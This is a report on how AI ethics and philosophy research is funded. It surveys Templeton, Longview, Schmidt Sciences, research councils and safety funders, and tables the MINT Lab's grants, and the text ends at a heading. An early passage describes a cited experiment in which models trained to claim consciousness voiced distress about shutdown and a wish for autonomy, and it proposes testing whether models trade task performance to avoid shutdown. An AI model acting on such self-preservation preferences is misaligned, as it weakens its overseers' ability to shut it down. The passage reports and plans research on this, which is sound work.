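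A contest of the kind Templeton World Charity Foundation has funded would need two theorists who disagree. One might hold that wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, while the other holds that it also requires the capacity to feel pleased at getting it. The experiment on choices could test the first theory, but the second theorist could accept every result and still insist that the agent felt nothing. The two would first have to agree on what would count as a sign of feeling in a machine. If they couldn't, they would be in the same position as the group in Arizona. The contest would be easier to run on animals, whose brains at least resemble ours.

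For Longview, they would cut most of the general theory and ask when developers should take an agent's stated preferences seriously. They could build on a 2026 experiment, cited in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, in which researchers trained models to claim that they were conscious. The models then expressed negative feelings about being shut down and a greater desire for autonomy, although the training examples contained neither.

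The team could train one copy of a model to claim consciousness and another to deny it, leave a third unchanged, and then test whether each would sacrifice part of its task to avoid being shut down. If only the first did, the preference might be part of a role it had learned to play. If all three did, and made similar trade-offs each time, developers would have more reason to take the preference seriously, though this still wouldn't prove that anything felt bad to the model.

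The proposal would also ask what a developer owes to an agent that passes the test, and when human safety should override its preferences. The theory of impact would be that AI companies could run the test before releasing a model. To link the work to existential risk, the researchers could argue that a company that took every stated preference at face value might hesitate to shut down a dangerous system. The illustrative joint project in the first section, at about US$718,000, would fall well within Longview's usual range for applied grants. The computer scientist, but not the philosopher, could also have applied for a research fellowship.

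Only the Longview version covers how people should treat the agent. Templeton World Charity Foundation raised that question in its earlier call for alternatives to the Turing test, but the question would add little to a contest between theories or to a physics of agency. The Longview version also has a drawback, because whether it is wrong to frustrate an agent's wants may depend on whether wanting involves feeling, and the researchers cut that issue. They could probably restore some of it under the heading of valence.

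### Where their interests overlap

Valence, or what makes an experience good or bad, is the clearest example of a philosophical topic that could appeal to both sides. Freitas-Groff thinks that even philosophers have said much less about it than about whether AI systems are conscious. A theory of valence that applied to animals and machines would be the kind of basic research Templeton likes, and Longview could use it to decide what would make an AI system's existence go well.

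Longview's 2026 call also invited religious thinkers into the field, which Freitas-Groff described as a new interest. Longview says these thinkers have distinctive perspectives on consciousness and moral status. Templeton would agree, but the two funders may want different work from them. The John Templeton Foundation might fund a study of what the idea of a soul can add to modern accounts of intelligence. Longview would probably be more interested in how churches and mosques will respond when some members become convinced that a chatbot has a soul.

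## What did one philosophy lab do with money from each kind of funder?

The MINT Lab has mostly studied the same few subjects regardless of who funded it, and Seth Lazar had usually started working on them before the lab received the money. The descriptions of the work varied more than the subjects. In 2024, for example, the lab won funding to study language-model agents as a way to enhance human agency, as systems that need a "moral conscience", and as a source of risk when unsupervised.

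### What each funder paid for

The table lists the external grants for AI research that appear on Lazar's CV, plus one from the Cosmos Institute that the CV omits. It gives each project's dates where known, and otherwise the year of the award. Australian dollars are converted at the rate assumed earlier, 65 US cents.

| When | Funder | Question or purpose | US$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021–June 2024 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | Do people lose moral skill when machines make moral decisions for them? | 233,680 | 6.5% |
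| April 2022–July 2026 | Australian Research Council (Future Fellowship) | When is it legitimate to exercise power by means of AI? | 663,454 | 18.4% |
| 2022 | Australian Research Council (Linkage Projects) | What are the social costs and benefits of AI in insurance? | 321,750 | 8.9% |
| 2022 | Insurance Australia Group | Same project | 227,500 | 6.3% |
| 2022 | ANU | Same project | 65,000 | 1.8% |
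| 2022 | Google | What kind of social thing is a language model, and how does it affect society? | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | AI2050 | Workshops on the normative philosophy of computing | 50,000 | 1.4% |
| 2024, for 9–10 months | OpenAI | How could developers give an agent a "moral conscience"? | 50,000 | 1.4% |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing DAF | Sociotechnical AI safety, with no set project | 480,000 | 13.3% |
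| November 2024–November 2027 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | How can language-model agents enhance human agency instead of replacing it? | 999,886 | 27.8% |
| 2024, deferred | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | A toolkit for sociotechnical AI safety | 500,000 | 13.9% |
| About 2025 | Cosmos Institute | Infrastructure for an open economy of AI agents | No sum given | – |
| **Total** | | | **3,601,270** | **100%** |

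Templeton World Charity Foundation gave 34% of the total and the Australian Research Council gave 27%. The two grants for sociotechnical AI safety also made up 27%. Companies gave 8%, and most of that came from the insurer.

Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Language Model Agents and Society* puts the larger Templeton grant at US$999,986, US$100 more than Lazar's figure. MINT Lab's *MINT Leads Successful AUD950k Linkage Project* describes the insurer's and ANU's contributions as additional to the council's, so the insurance project had A$945,000 in all. The "moral conscience" grant, which Lazar shared with three other investigators, is the lab's only listed money from OpenAI. OpenAI offered US$10,000 to US$100,000 per project for research on the effects of AI agents and ways to make them safe and accountable.

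CSET may not count as a safety funder. CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* describes a scheme that pays outside teams to study technical questions with possible implications for national security. Lazar's grant may have come through this scheme, though CSET's partial list of grantees doesn't include him. Without CSET, the share from safety funders falls to about 13%.

The table's biggest omission is ANU's A$5.5 million for Humanising Machine Intelligence, which is about as much as everything in the table combined but paid for a larger team. It also omits two earlier research-council grants, on war and on risk, and the salaries that universities paid. Using an exchange rate of 75 cents would matter less, raising the council's share to 30% and lowering Templeton's to 32%.

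### Did the topics follow the money?

Lazar was working on most of these topics before he received funding for them. He gave talks on legitimacy, authority and explanation at three universities in 2019, and the fellowship on legitimate AI began in 2022. His work on insurance pricing came two years before the insurance grant.

The lab's work on safety also began before the Survival and Flourishing gift, which came in 2024. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* summarises a 2023 article in which he and Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued against a narrowly technical approach to AI safety. That November the lab helped to run a workshop at Stanford. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports that the workshop brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability,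 transparency and ethics in AI.

It is harder to tell whether the lab's interest in language-model agents came before the funding. Lazar's *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024), an essay on the agents' likely effects on society, appeared several months before the second Templeton grant began. But academics write applications long before a grant starts, so the essay and the application may have been developed at the same time.

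A rough check of MINT Lab's publication list shows no sign of a rush towards AI agents, the funder's topic, after the Templeton grant began. By the lab's own dates, none of the six items from before 2024 is mainly about agents. Two of the six from 2024 are (33%), and both came out before the grant began. Of the 18 from 2025 and early 2026, five are mainly about agents (28%). There are too few papers for the difference in share to mean anything. Improvements in the agents themselves probably did more than the grant to attract the lab's attention.

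Moral skill is the topic the lab is most likely to have taken up because of a grant. Lazar's CV dates the Templeton World Charity Foundation's award for *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* to 2019, and a philosophy journal published his main paper on the subject, written with Nick Schuster, in 2024. The team proposed to investigate whether automation weakens moral skill, but also committed to part of the answer in advance, since it would "also argue" that AI lets people improve their moral skill in other areas. That commitment gave Lazar some reason to avoid concluding that AI makes people worse all round, though he may have made it because he already believed the argument.

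### Which grants paid for which papers?

One paper can draw on several grants. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) thank OpenAI, Templeton World Charity Foundation and the Australian Research Council. The council grant appears from its number to be the one for the insurance project, although the paper is about whether language models can recognise what matters morally in a situation.

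The researchers gave six models 12 moral cases from earlier studies and asked them to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and identify what other information would help. A small group of people answered the same questions. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and some did better, even though the researchers had selected the best of four to six human answers to each case.

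Kilov and colleagues suspected that the cases were too easy because whoever wrote them had already removed everything irrelevant. For a second experiment, they wrote 12 new cases that buried the relevant facts among other details. A case about a refund might say that the customer had broken the product, but also mention the weather and the colour of the shop's carpet. Several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result doesn't show how today's models would do. The method should still work on newer models if researchers keep writing new cases.

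The paper fits the aims of two of its three funders well. OpenAI had paid for work on a moral conscience for agents, and an agent can't act on a moral consideration it hasn't noticed. The second Templeton project had promised ways to test models' "ethical sensitivity", and the paper provides one. The paper is only loosely connected to the insurance grant, though an insurer does have reason to care whether a claims system would notice that a customer filed late because of a hospital stay.

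Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the 30 items on the lab's publication list is about insurance. The project's lawyers, sociologist and industry partners may have published elsewhere, and the team had also promised workshops, practical guidance and software. The most likely reason for the acknowledgement, though, is that grants pay for people, and a research fellow on one grant will often help with a colleague's paper on another subject. A lab with several grants at once can move effort between them more easily than you would guess from the titles.

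Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) thank the research-council fellowship and Templeton World Charity Foundation in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They argue that AI agents controlled by the dominant online platforms would increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave those platforms, and that developers should instead build agents that answer to the user. The paper fits both grants because it is about private power and what agents should do for people.

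The paper also fits the Cosmos grant almost perfectly, but its acknowledgements don't mention Cosmos. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing the Second Cohort of Cosmos Grants* describes Lazar's project as countering "the centralizing power of platform companies" that are building agents. The grant may have come too late for this paper or paid for something else, so the lab's budget can't be reconstructed from its acknowledgements.

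### Agency, power and safety

The lab adjusted its grant descriptions to funders more than it adjusted its topics. Daily Nous' *Mid-Career Philosophers Win ARC Future Fellowships* reproduces the summary of Lazar's fellowship, which is about power. According to the summary, governments and companies use AI to exercise power over citizens, who are unsure whether to accept it, and the project would help to make Australia "a global leader in the study and design of legitimate AI". That phrase would have appealed to the council's interest in national benefit.

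In Templeton's description of the agents project, the team would work out norms for "virtuous" agents that "scaffold and enhance, rather than supplant, human agency". Stone's announcement of the same grant on the lab's website, *MINT Secures ~USD1m Grant for Language Model Agents Research*, used more political terms. The aims it listed included shifting "online power dynamics" and designing a safe, decentralised economy of agents.

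The two descriptions often fit the same result. For example, an agent that finds its user a cheaper shop gives the user more choice and the platform less control. But someone who leaves every complaint to an agent might win more refunds and gradually forget how to argue a case in person. That person would have more power over shops and perhaps less agency. This would have to count as a problem in the Templeton project, but could reasonably count as a success in a project about power.

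The lab described its work in a third way for safety funders. In the *Science* article, sociotechnical safety meant studying the risks of AI in the context of the society around it. In *MINT Lab Secures Grant for Sociotechnical AI Safety Research*, which announced the Survival and Flourishing gift, Stone used the term to mean combining several disciplines with technical research on "direct risks" from AI systems that act without immediate human supervision. Stone's definition is narrower and closer to what safety funders worry about. For example, facial recognition operated by a police officer would fit the *Science* definition much better than Stone's.

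Descriptions of Lazar's work as a whole changed too. A profile in The Conversation seems to date from about 2022. Three later profiles, each titled with his name, come from SCAI (2023, on a Singapore government website), MINT Lab (apparently early 2024) and the Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy (this year).

| Profile | What the lab works on | AI funders new to the list |
|---|---|---|
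| The Conversation | "moral and political philosophy of AI" | Australian Research Council, Templeton World Charity Foundation, Insurance Australia Group |
| SCAI | "normative philosophy of computing" | AI2050 |
| MINT Lab | "sociotechnical AI safety and the moral and political philosophy of AI" | Google, OpenAI |
| Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy | "AI safety, governance, and resilience" | Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET |

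The lab probably began using the word "safety" before it received the Survival and Flourishing gift, because the third profile already puts safety first and doesn't mention that funder. Many other researchers also began to talk about safety in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular. The second profile is a better example of the lab matching its wording to its funding, since "normative philosophy of computing" is the field that AI2050 was paying the lab to build.

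The emphasis may also have changed. In 2023 Lazar co-wrote an essay questioning whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority. In 2024 he gave several lectures on what, if anything, to do now about catastrophic risk, and in 2025 he and his student Tim Dubber argued that military AI agents built for cyber-attacks could cause a catastrophe. These positions are compatible, because someone can doubt that extinction is the most urgent problem and still take an attack on power grids seriously. Dubber was the lead author of the 2025 paper, so any change partly reflects who had joined the lab.

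The safety funder doesn't seem to have required the lab to share its views. It gave the money after the critical essay, and the lab lists David Thorstad as an affiliate and J. Dmitri Gallow as a former member, both of whom have criticised arguments for giving priority to AI catastrophe. But the lab also has ties to safety funders. In 2024–25 Lazar helped decide which other safety projects got money as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also reviewed applications for the AI Safety Fund and the UK government's AI safety institute.

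### The move to Johns Hopkins

The lab says it moved in January 2025, but Lazar's CV lists 2026 as the start of his new post, and Australian National University's *Automatic Authorities* lists the fellowship as running until July 2026. The lab is now part of a school of government in Washington, D.C., and lists 23 people, ten of them visitors.

It has three projects. Normative Competence studies how anyone could know that an AI system recognises and acts on the reasons that apply to it. This extends the work on moral skill to machines. Governing Agents covers the subjects of the second Templeton grant. Post-AGI Political Philosophy is about how people should live together once AI can do most of what they can do with a computer. It is the closest of the three to the fellowship, though much more speculative. The Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy's *Research* also features work by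 Lazar and two colleagues on how legal rules and methods could help align AI.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, show what the work on agents has become. At present, websites can block a user's agent as if it were a malicious bot, often without telling anyone. The paper proposes three principles:

- People who may use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead.
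- Agents should say what they are doing and for whom, and platforms should say how they treat agents.
- Platforms should restrict agents only to deal with concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means available.

A shop could then slow down an agent that sent it thousands of refund requests an hour, but it couldn't block all agents just because their users had become better at complaining.

One objection is that open access would help companies that collect data to train their models. In 2025, traffic from these companies at times reached 32 times the traffic from agents acting for users. Pattison and colleagues reply that platforms could still block collectors that hide their identity, and that an agent exceeds its user's authority if it also gathers training data. This reply depends on reliable identification, and platforms and developers have not yet agreed on how to do that.

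The paper nearly answers a question in the Templeton grant about what agents should be permitted to do. It has no funding note after its conclusion, so its connection to the grant is a guess. One author works for Imbue, an AI company, and developers of agents would gain from the rules the paper proposes.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an AI system could be a person without being able to feel anything, a question that does not appear in any of the lab's listed grants. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of what is good counts as a full and equal member of society. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling, so a future system could have claims on society even if nobody ever found out whether it was conscious.

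They don't think any current system has these capacities, and they expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. They reject the obvious response of requiring feeling as well, because they think a liberal state shouldn't make anybody's standing depend on an inspection of their inner life. But they also doubt that artificial persons should simply get human rights. If a system can make a thousand copies of itself before an election, it is hard to say how many votes it should have. They conclude that political philosophers need to work out new terms for living together. In 2023, Lazar had briefly defended abandoning Rawls's account of the person instead.

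Lazar lectured on this subject in April 2025, while the fellowship and the second Templeton grant were running, and either could be interpreted broadly enough to cover it. Still, the paper is the best evidence that the lab's researchers can pursue a question before a funder asks it.

### What one successful lab cannot show

Lazar's CV lists only the applications that succeeded. If funders had rejected proposals on other subjects, the CV wouldn't show it, and the lab's interests would seem closer to its funders' than they were. There is also no way to tell which papers the lab would have written with no money, or with the same money and no conditions.

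Lazar was also an unusually strong applicant. By 2019 he had two research-council grants and a multi-million-dollar university project. A philosopher in that position can bring a topic to several funders and wait for one to agree. Someone finishing a doctorate may have to take whichever topic comes with a salary, but this lab's record doesn't show how often that happens.

OpenAI gave Duke University's Moral Attitudes and Decisions Lab US$1 million to study how AI could predict people's moral judgements, according to AI News' *OpenAI funds $1 million study on AI and morality at Duke University* (2024). The grant is 20 times what OpenAI gave Lazar and his co-investigators, and about as much as Templeton's whole grant on agents. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a professor of practical ethics, leads the project with Jana Schaich Borg. The team imagines a "moral GPS" that could guide people's decisions.

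OpenAI was therefore paying two groups of philosophers who disagree about method. Kilov and colleagues argue that predicting moral judgements is different from reasoning well about morality. They give the example of mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller. The Duke team could reply that an agent has to operate among people, so it must be able to predict what they will object to, whether or not they are right.

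The two labs also stood to lose different amounts. If OpenAI had disliked the MINT Lab's conclusions and never funded it again, the lab would have lost the source of about 1% of its listed funding. The same decision would do much more harm to a team that depends on one company for US$1 million.

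## Which normative questions are well funded, and which are not?

All the main outside funders either ask for research on who should have power over AI or have paid for some. They give much less support to research on what AI agents owe people other than their users, or on how people should live if machines do most of the work. Funders that pay for both technical safety and normative research seem to give more money to technical safety, but there are no reliable totals for either.

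### Eight questions and four kinds of funder

The table leaves out university schemes, since only a university's own staff can usually apply to them. It counts the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project as a safety funder because of its aims. The codes are:

- **Named:** a call, programme or list of priorities in force at some point in 2026 raises the question.
- **Funded:** no such document raises it, but the funder has paid for at least one project on it since 2022.
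- **None known:** neither of these applies.

| Question | Templeton foundations | Schmidt Sciences | Research councils | Safety funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue and human flourishing | Named (Intelligence Venture) | Named (AI2050) | None known | None known |
| Whose values AI should follow | Funded (MINT Lab's agents project) | Named (Trustworthy AI) | None known | Named (Longview) |
| Machine moral status | Named (Intelligence Venture) | None known | None known | Named (Longview) |
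| Power and legitimacy | Named (Intelligence Venture) | Named (AI2050) | Funded (Lazar's fellowship) | Named (Coefficient Giving) |
| Fairness and distribution | None known | Named (AI2050) | Funded (insurance project) | Named (Coefficient Giving) |
| Work and meaning | Named (meaning-making topic) | Named (AI2050) | None known | None known |
| Catastrophic risk | Named (Intelligence Venture) | Named (AI2050, Trustworthy AI) | None known | Named (Coefficient Giving) |
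| Obligations to future generations | None known | None known | Funded (Steele's project) | Funded (Global Priorities Institute) |

Two of these cells are based on funding that isn't specifically for AI, namely Templeton's topic on meaning and Katie Steele's Australian grant. The councils have no "Named" cells because their open competitions let applicants choose the topic.

"Named" is a weak test, because a funder can mention a question without committing any money to it. Four of the John Templeton Foundation's five "Named" cells depend on a few sentences about the Intelligence Venture. The foundation puts "philosophers and ethicists" first in its list of likely grantees, but doesn't reserve any of the money for them. Similarly, AI2050's place in the first row depends on one mention of "human and societal flourishing", which Manyika gives as an example under the problem of helping institutions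 keep up with AI.

"None known" is also uncertain. Grant databases often contain little detail about a project and may omit private gifts. Councils publish lists of grant winners, which some safety funders don't, so "None known" is more reliable for councils.

### Where the funders overlap

Power and legitimacy is the only row with all four funders, but they are interested in different parts of the topic. Templeton asks who should steer AI, and AI2050 asks how governments can keep up with it. Lazar's council fellowship is about the legitimate use of power, while safety funders mostly want to prevent dangerous concentrations of it.

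A safety funder can raise a political question without asking what political philosophers would most want to know. Astralis Foundation's recent call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about US$10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can influence AI. Most grants will be between US$100,000 and US$2 million. The foundation argues that AI is more likely to be safe and beneficial if more democracies help to shape it. A philosopher might argue, for reasons unrelated to safety, that everyone else is entitled to a say even if two countries could make AI equally safe on their own.

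Among calls relevant to fairness, Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on health and wellbeing was unusually broad. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) lists grants from under US$100,000 to US$10 million, for infrastructure and policy as well as research. A philosopher working on who should bear the risks of medical AI may have had to compete with applicants proposing infrastructure projects.

Three columns also cover whose values AI should follow. Longview's version is broader than most, because it wants AI companies to develop models that "consider the interests of sentient beings", which would include animals and perhaps other AI systems as well as users.

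### Questions with one main funder, or none

Templeton is almost the only funder of research on virtue and AI, and safety funders are almost the only ones paying for research on future generations. Safety funders' role has grown again since the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford closed. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder, has given US$5.3 million to the London School of Economics (LSE) for a Global Priorities Research Group. The group's leaders, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, both worked at the Oxford institute.

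According to Weinberg's *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* (2026), the LSE group will mainly study the large-scale challenges of transformative AI. It will also study value and rational choice, and how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and possibly AI systems. The gift is about 24 times the size of Steele's grant, but probably only part of it will fund work on future generations.

Councils would probably accept more work on AI ethics than the table suggests if researchers proposed it. *Philosophers Among Recent ARC Future Fellowship Winners* (Weinberg 2026) describes two of this year's Australian awards, neither of which is mainly about the ethics of AI. Guillermo Badia will develop logics, with applications in AI, that help machines reason about data with numerical scores. Stephanie Collins will build an ethical framework for business corporations.

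The topic of work and meaning gets more attention in calls for proposals than in known grants. AI2050's tenth hard problem includes "a world without economic striving", but the philosophers it has chosen mostly work on other things. It isn't clear that anyone is paying a philosopher to ask whether people would be worse off without jobs if they kept their incomes.

The table has no row for what an AI agent owes third parties, such as the shop in the refund example, because no funder treats it as a separate subject. Templeton is more interested in the user's character, Schmidt Sciences in the user's intentions, and safety funders in catastrophe. The MINT Lab's Templeton grant is probably the closest match, but its main theme is human agency.

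### AI companies

AI companies have given little to outside philosophers, despite their obvious interest in how their systems should behave. The best-known grant is OpenAI's US$1 million to Duke University. heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* describes it as three years of support from OpenAI's non-profit, ending in 2025. Duke's own record, *Making Moral AI*, instead names OpenAI LP, the company's for-profit partnership, as the donor and gives dates from July 2022 to June 2026. It doesn't give a sum or describe the research. Heise also reported that the project's leader, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, said he was not allowed to talk about the work, though the team has since published some of it.

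The Duke team treats a person's considered judgement as the standard. In *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg explains that people would train the team's "moral GPS" while calm and correct it when it got their views wrong. It would later warn them about decisions that conflicted with those views. It might remind a customer who had lost their temper with a shop that they disapprove of exaggerated complaints, but it would not warn a customer who had calmly concluded that big shops deserve to be cheated.

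*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which acknowledges OpenAI's support, suggests that even predicting people's moral decisions will be difficult. The researchers interviewed people about three pairs of patients who needed a kidney. A simple linear model gives a patient a fixed number of points for each feature and adds them up. Many participants didn't think this way. Someone might count a patient's first child heavily and a fourth child hardly at all. Others relied on rules, and some changed their minds as they talked. A survey that recorded only their final answers would have missed much of this.

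The researchers recommend adding short interviews to surveys and combining points with rules. They also warn that if many people's views are combined into one policy, the combined model won't represent the group unless the models of individuals are accurate. They suggest citizens' assemblies, in which people discuss an issue before reaching a shared position. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may reason differently.

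Other kinds of funder have also supported this research. The Future of Life Institute, a safety funder, earlier recommended US$200,000 for Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke. The institute's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* describes a plan to make AI systems consider promises, rights, family roles and motives as well as consequences. Schaich Borg also reports funding from Templeton World Charity Foundation. Research on moral AI can evidently appeal to a company that wants better products, a charity interested in human morality and a donor worried about dangerous systems.

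OpenAI's charitable giving has grown greatly, but most of the new money has gone to other causes. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces US$50 million for 163 American non-profits that provide community services, arts or local journalism. This second round of such funding is 50 times the size of the Duke grant. The money is unrestricted, so a recipient could hire an ethicist, but it is meant to help these organisations explore how AI could strengthen their work.

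### The Cosmos Institute

The Cosmos Institute, which gave Lazar a grant for work on AI agents, supports what it calls "philosopher-builders", technologists who try to turn philosophical ideas into software. Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* lists typical awards of US$1,000 to US$10,000, with 90 days to build a prototype. Cosmos runs one group of grants, on truth-seeking, with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation. These grants draw on a pool of US$1 million in cash and computing credits.

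The Cosmos Institute has a classical liberal outlook. It launched with reason, decentralization and autonomy as its guiding principles, and it has run seminars with Liberty Fund, a foundation that promotes the study of a free society. In *Announcing Cosmos Grants*, it says it seeks a path beyond both "dystopian risks" and "accelerationist transhumanism". It is therefore unlikely to appeal to philosophers who think extinction is the most important issue, or to those who want AI to transform humanity as fast as possible.

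One Cosmos grantee built Priori, a tool that lists choices a model made in an answer, such as its tone and the values it assumed, and lets the user change them. Someone who asked for a letter to a shop could see that the model had used an outraged tone and make it more polite. The tool gives the user more control but doesn't address whether the user owes the shop an honest account of what happened. Each round of Cosmos grants starts from "a conviction about what AI should strengthen", so the funder has already answered a large part of the normative question, and the remaining work is mostly engineering.

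Some of the other projects are further from normative research. One grantee trained a language model to track how the meanings of words changed between 1990 and 2019. Another studied why models follow instructions hidden in the text they process, a project that a technical safety funder could easily have supported.

The grants are also too small for a laboratory. The usual maximum would cover about 1.4% of the first section's illustrative joint project. A separate scheme offers academics in the humanities and social sciences AI tools and computing credits, typically worth less than US$5,000. Cosmos Institute also offers the *Cosmos Senior Research Fellowship*, which accepts no applications. An anonymous committee chooses the fellows from confidential nominations. One fellow, Philipp Koralus, holds a chair in philosophy and AI at Oxford.

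### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon. In 2025 the MacArthur Foundation announced that the coalition would commit US$500 million over five years to work on AI in democracy, education, culture, the economy and security. That averages US$100 million a year, about five times the yearly funding of Templeton's Intelligence Venture.

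Members will probably give much of this money through their own grants in those areas. Their pooled fund has been much smaller to date. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten grants of US$500,000 each, US$3 million for a project called AI Civics, and US$10 million for an open call. These total less than 4% of the US$500 million.

The coalition's guiding idea is the democratic one that people who live with AI should help decide how others build and use it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the aim as reducing the influence of wealthy developers. The first grants fit this description. The AI Now Institute will study how to hold AI to account for its effects on labour, climate and government, and AI Civics will host discussions in public libraries about how communities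 can have a say.

Philosophers will find this money harder to use than the list of subjects suggests. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers US$75,000 to US$1 million for up to three years, and the humanities are one of its three areas. But it excludes projects that are mainly research and don't advance "community leadership and action". The affected community has to define the goals, so a philosopher would probably need to join someone else's project.

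Still, the call could support work on duties to third parties. Shop workers who answer complaints from AI agents all day could propose standards for those agents and ask a philosopher to help, so the project would begin with the people affected. But the workers might want rules that made complaining difficult, and those rules would affect customers too. The principle that affected people should decide doesn't settle which group should get its way.

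The coalition also wants AI to enhance workers "rather than replace them". A philosopher who thought people might live better without jobs would have to argue against that position, whereas AI2050's tenth problem leaves the question open.

### Is normative research starved of money?

Some philosophers might say that funders starve normative research while they spend freely on technical safety. These are the closest comparisons available:

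| Source of money | Technical safety | Closest normative funding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US$6.3 million in 2024 | US$250,000–333,000 a year to Duke | 19–25 to 1 |
| Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures | About US$40 million for one call | US$5.3 million to LSE | 7.5 to 1 |
| British programmes | £27 million for the Alignment Project | £15.9 million for BRAID | 1.7 to 1 |

The OpenAI figure comes from the non-profit's 2024 tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which lists US$7,610,333 in grants. Fourteen grants, worth US$4,927,000, were for "superalignment", OpenAI's term for research on keeping AI under control once it is much more capable than people. Two more, worth US$1,333,333, were for other safety work. Safety received 82% of the money, and the rest went to subjects such as education, farming and economic opportunity.

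None of the 22 grants has ethics or philosophy in its description. But the return omits the Duke grant, presumably because the for-profit partnership paid for it, so it may omit others. The return also gives almost no detail about each project, so some of the superalignment money could have paid for philosophical work.

The other two ratios are rougher. The two British programmes cover different lengths of time, BRAID's budget isn't only for ethics, and the LSE group won't work only on AI. All three comparisons show a gap in the same direction, but its size varies so much that an average would be meaningless.

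No reliable total exists for either side, because AI companies don't publish everything they spend on their own safety researchers and ethicists, and some grants belong on both sides, including Lazar's for sociotechnical safety. The largest uncertainty is how to treat Humanity AI. If all of its US$100 million a year counted as normative work, it would exceed every technical sum in the table, but most of that money would be excluded if only academic research counted.

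Philosophers may have enough money even if funders spend less on their work than on technical research, because philosophy can be much cheaper. If a philosopher working alone costs a sixth as much as a team, as in the first section's budget, a funder could spend six times as much on technical research and still support equal numbers of projects. This argument is weaker for joint research, which also needs engineers. "Starved" therefore seems too strong for normative research as a whole, but reasonable for joint projects on the everyday duties of AI agents.

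A better measure would be the number of good proposals that fail for lack of money. Longview had to leave some good projects unfunded in 2025, but it hasn't said how many were philosophical. Few funders publish separate success rates for philosophers of AI.

Early-career philosophers may be the worst served by current funding. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Philosophers Win Grant to Continue Philosophy of AI Summer Graduate Training Program* that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has given US$580,000 to a summer programme in Boston on AI ethics and the philosophy of science of AI. It trains about ten PhD students a year, but they may find few research grants when they graduate. None of AI2050's 22 new early-career fellows is a philosopher, according to Weinberg (2026) in *Philosopher Among New AI2050 Senior Fellows*.

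## Does funding change what philosophers study or conclude?

Funding probably changes what philosophers study more than what they conclude. But most of the evidence comes from medicine and computer science, and studies that measure how grants affect philosophers are hard to find. A funder can also influence a field by choosing whom to pay, without pressuring anyone.

### Four routes of influence

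Suppose a safety funder starts making grants to philosophers, and five years later twice as many philosophy papers are about extinction. At least four things could have happened:

| Route | What happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The funder paid philosophers who already worked on extinction, and they wrote more | Even before the award, winners were closer to the funder's interests than equally good applicants who lost |
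| Steering | Philosophers switched to extinction to win grants | Applicants moved towards the topic when the money appeared, and away when it ran out |
| Framing | Philosophers began to describe the same work as being about extinction, or held back results the funder wouldn't like | One result reads differently in papers for different funders, or unwelcome results never appear |
| Survival | Philosophers who worked on other things left for lack of money | Among people who finished doctorates together, those with fundable topics more often kept academic jobs |

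Selection and steering are easy to confuse because in both cases the grantees end up working on what the funder likes. A researcher would need to see the failed applications to tell them apart, and few funders release those. AI2050 has none to release because it chooses its fellows from closed nominations.

Framing is easiest to detect where many teams run the same experiment. Oostrom compared double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics under different sponsors. Oostrom told Drug Discovery News that most of the sponsorship effect came from publication bias, meaning that disappointing trials were less likely to be published. Philosophers don't repeat the same argument under different sponsors. The nearest equivalent is to compare how one laboratory describes the same project to several funders, as with the MINT Lab's work on AI agents.

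The best chance to study survival comes when funders withdraw money for reasons unrelated to the quality of anyone's work. In a few years, a researcher could check whether scholars who lost grants in the National Endowment for the Humanities' mass termination of 2025 are less likely to have academic jobs than those who kept their grants. The John Templeton Foundation's decision to close its philosophy and theology department allows a similar test of steering. According to Daily Nous' *Future of Templeton Philosophy Funding Uncertain*, the foundation said it would keep supporting philosophers through interdisciplinary projects. If philosophers who had relied on the department went looking for scientific partners, and comparable colleagues didn't, the money was probably the reason.

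A field can change through selection or survival even if nobody in it changes their mind. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) uses models to show that selection can affect how much risk scientists take, independently of their choices.

### How honest researchers can reach a biased consensus

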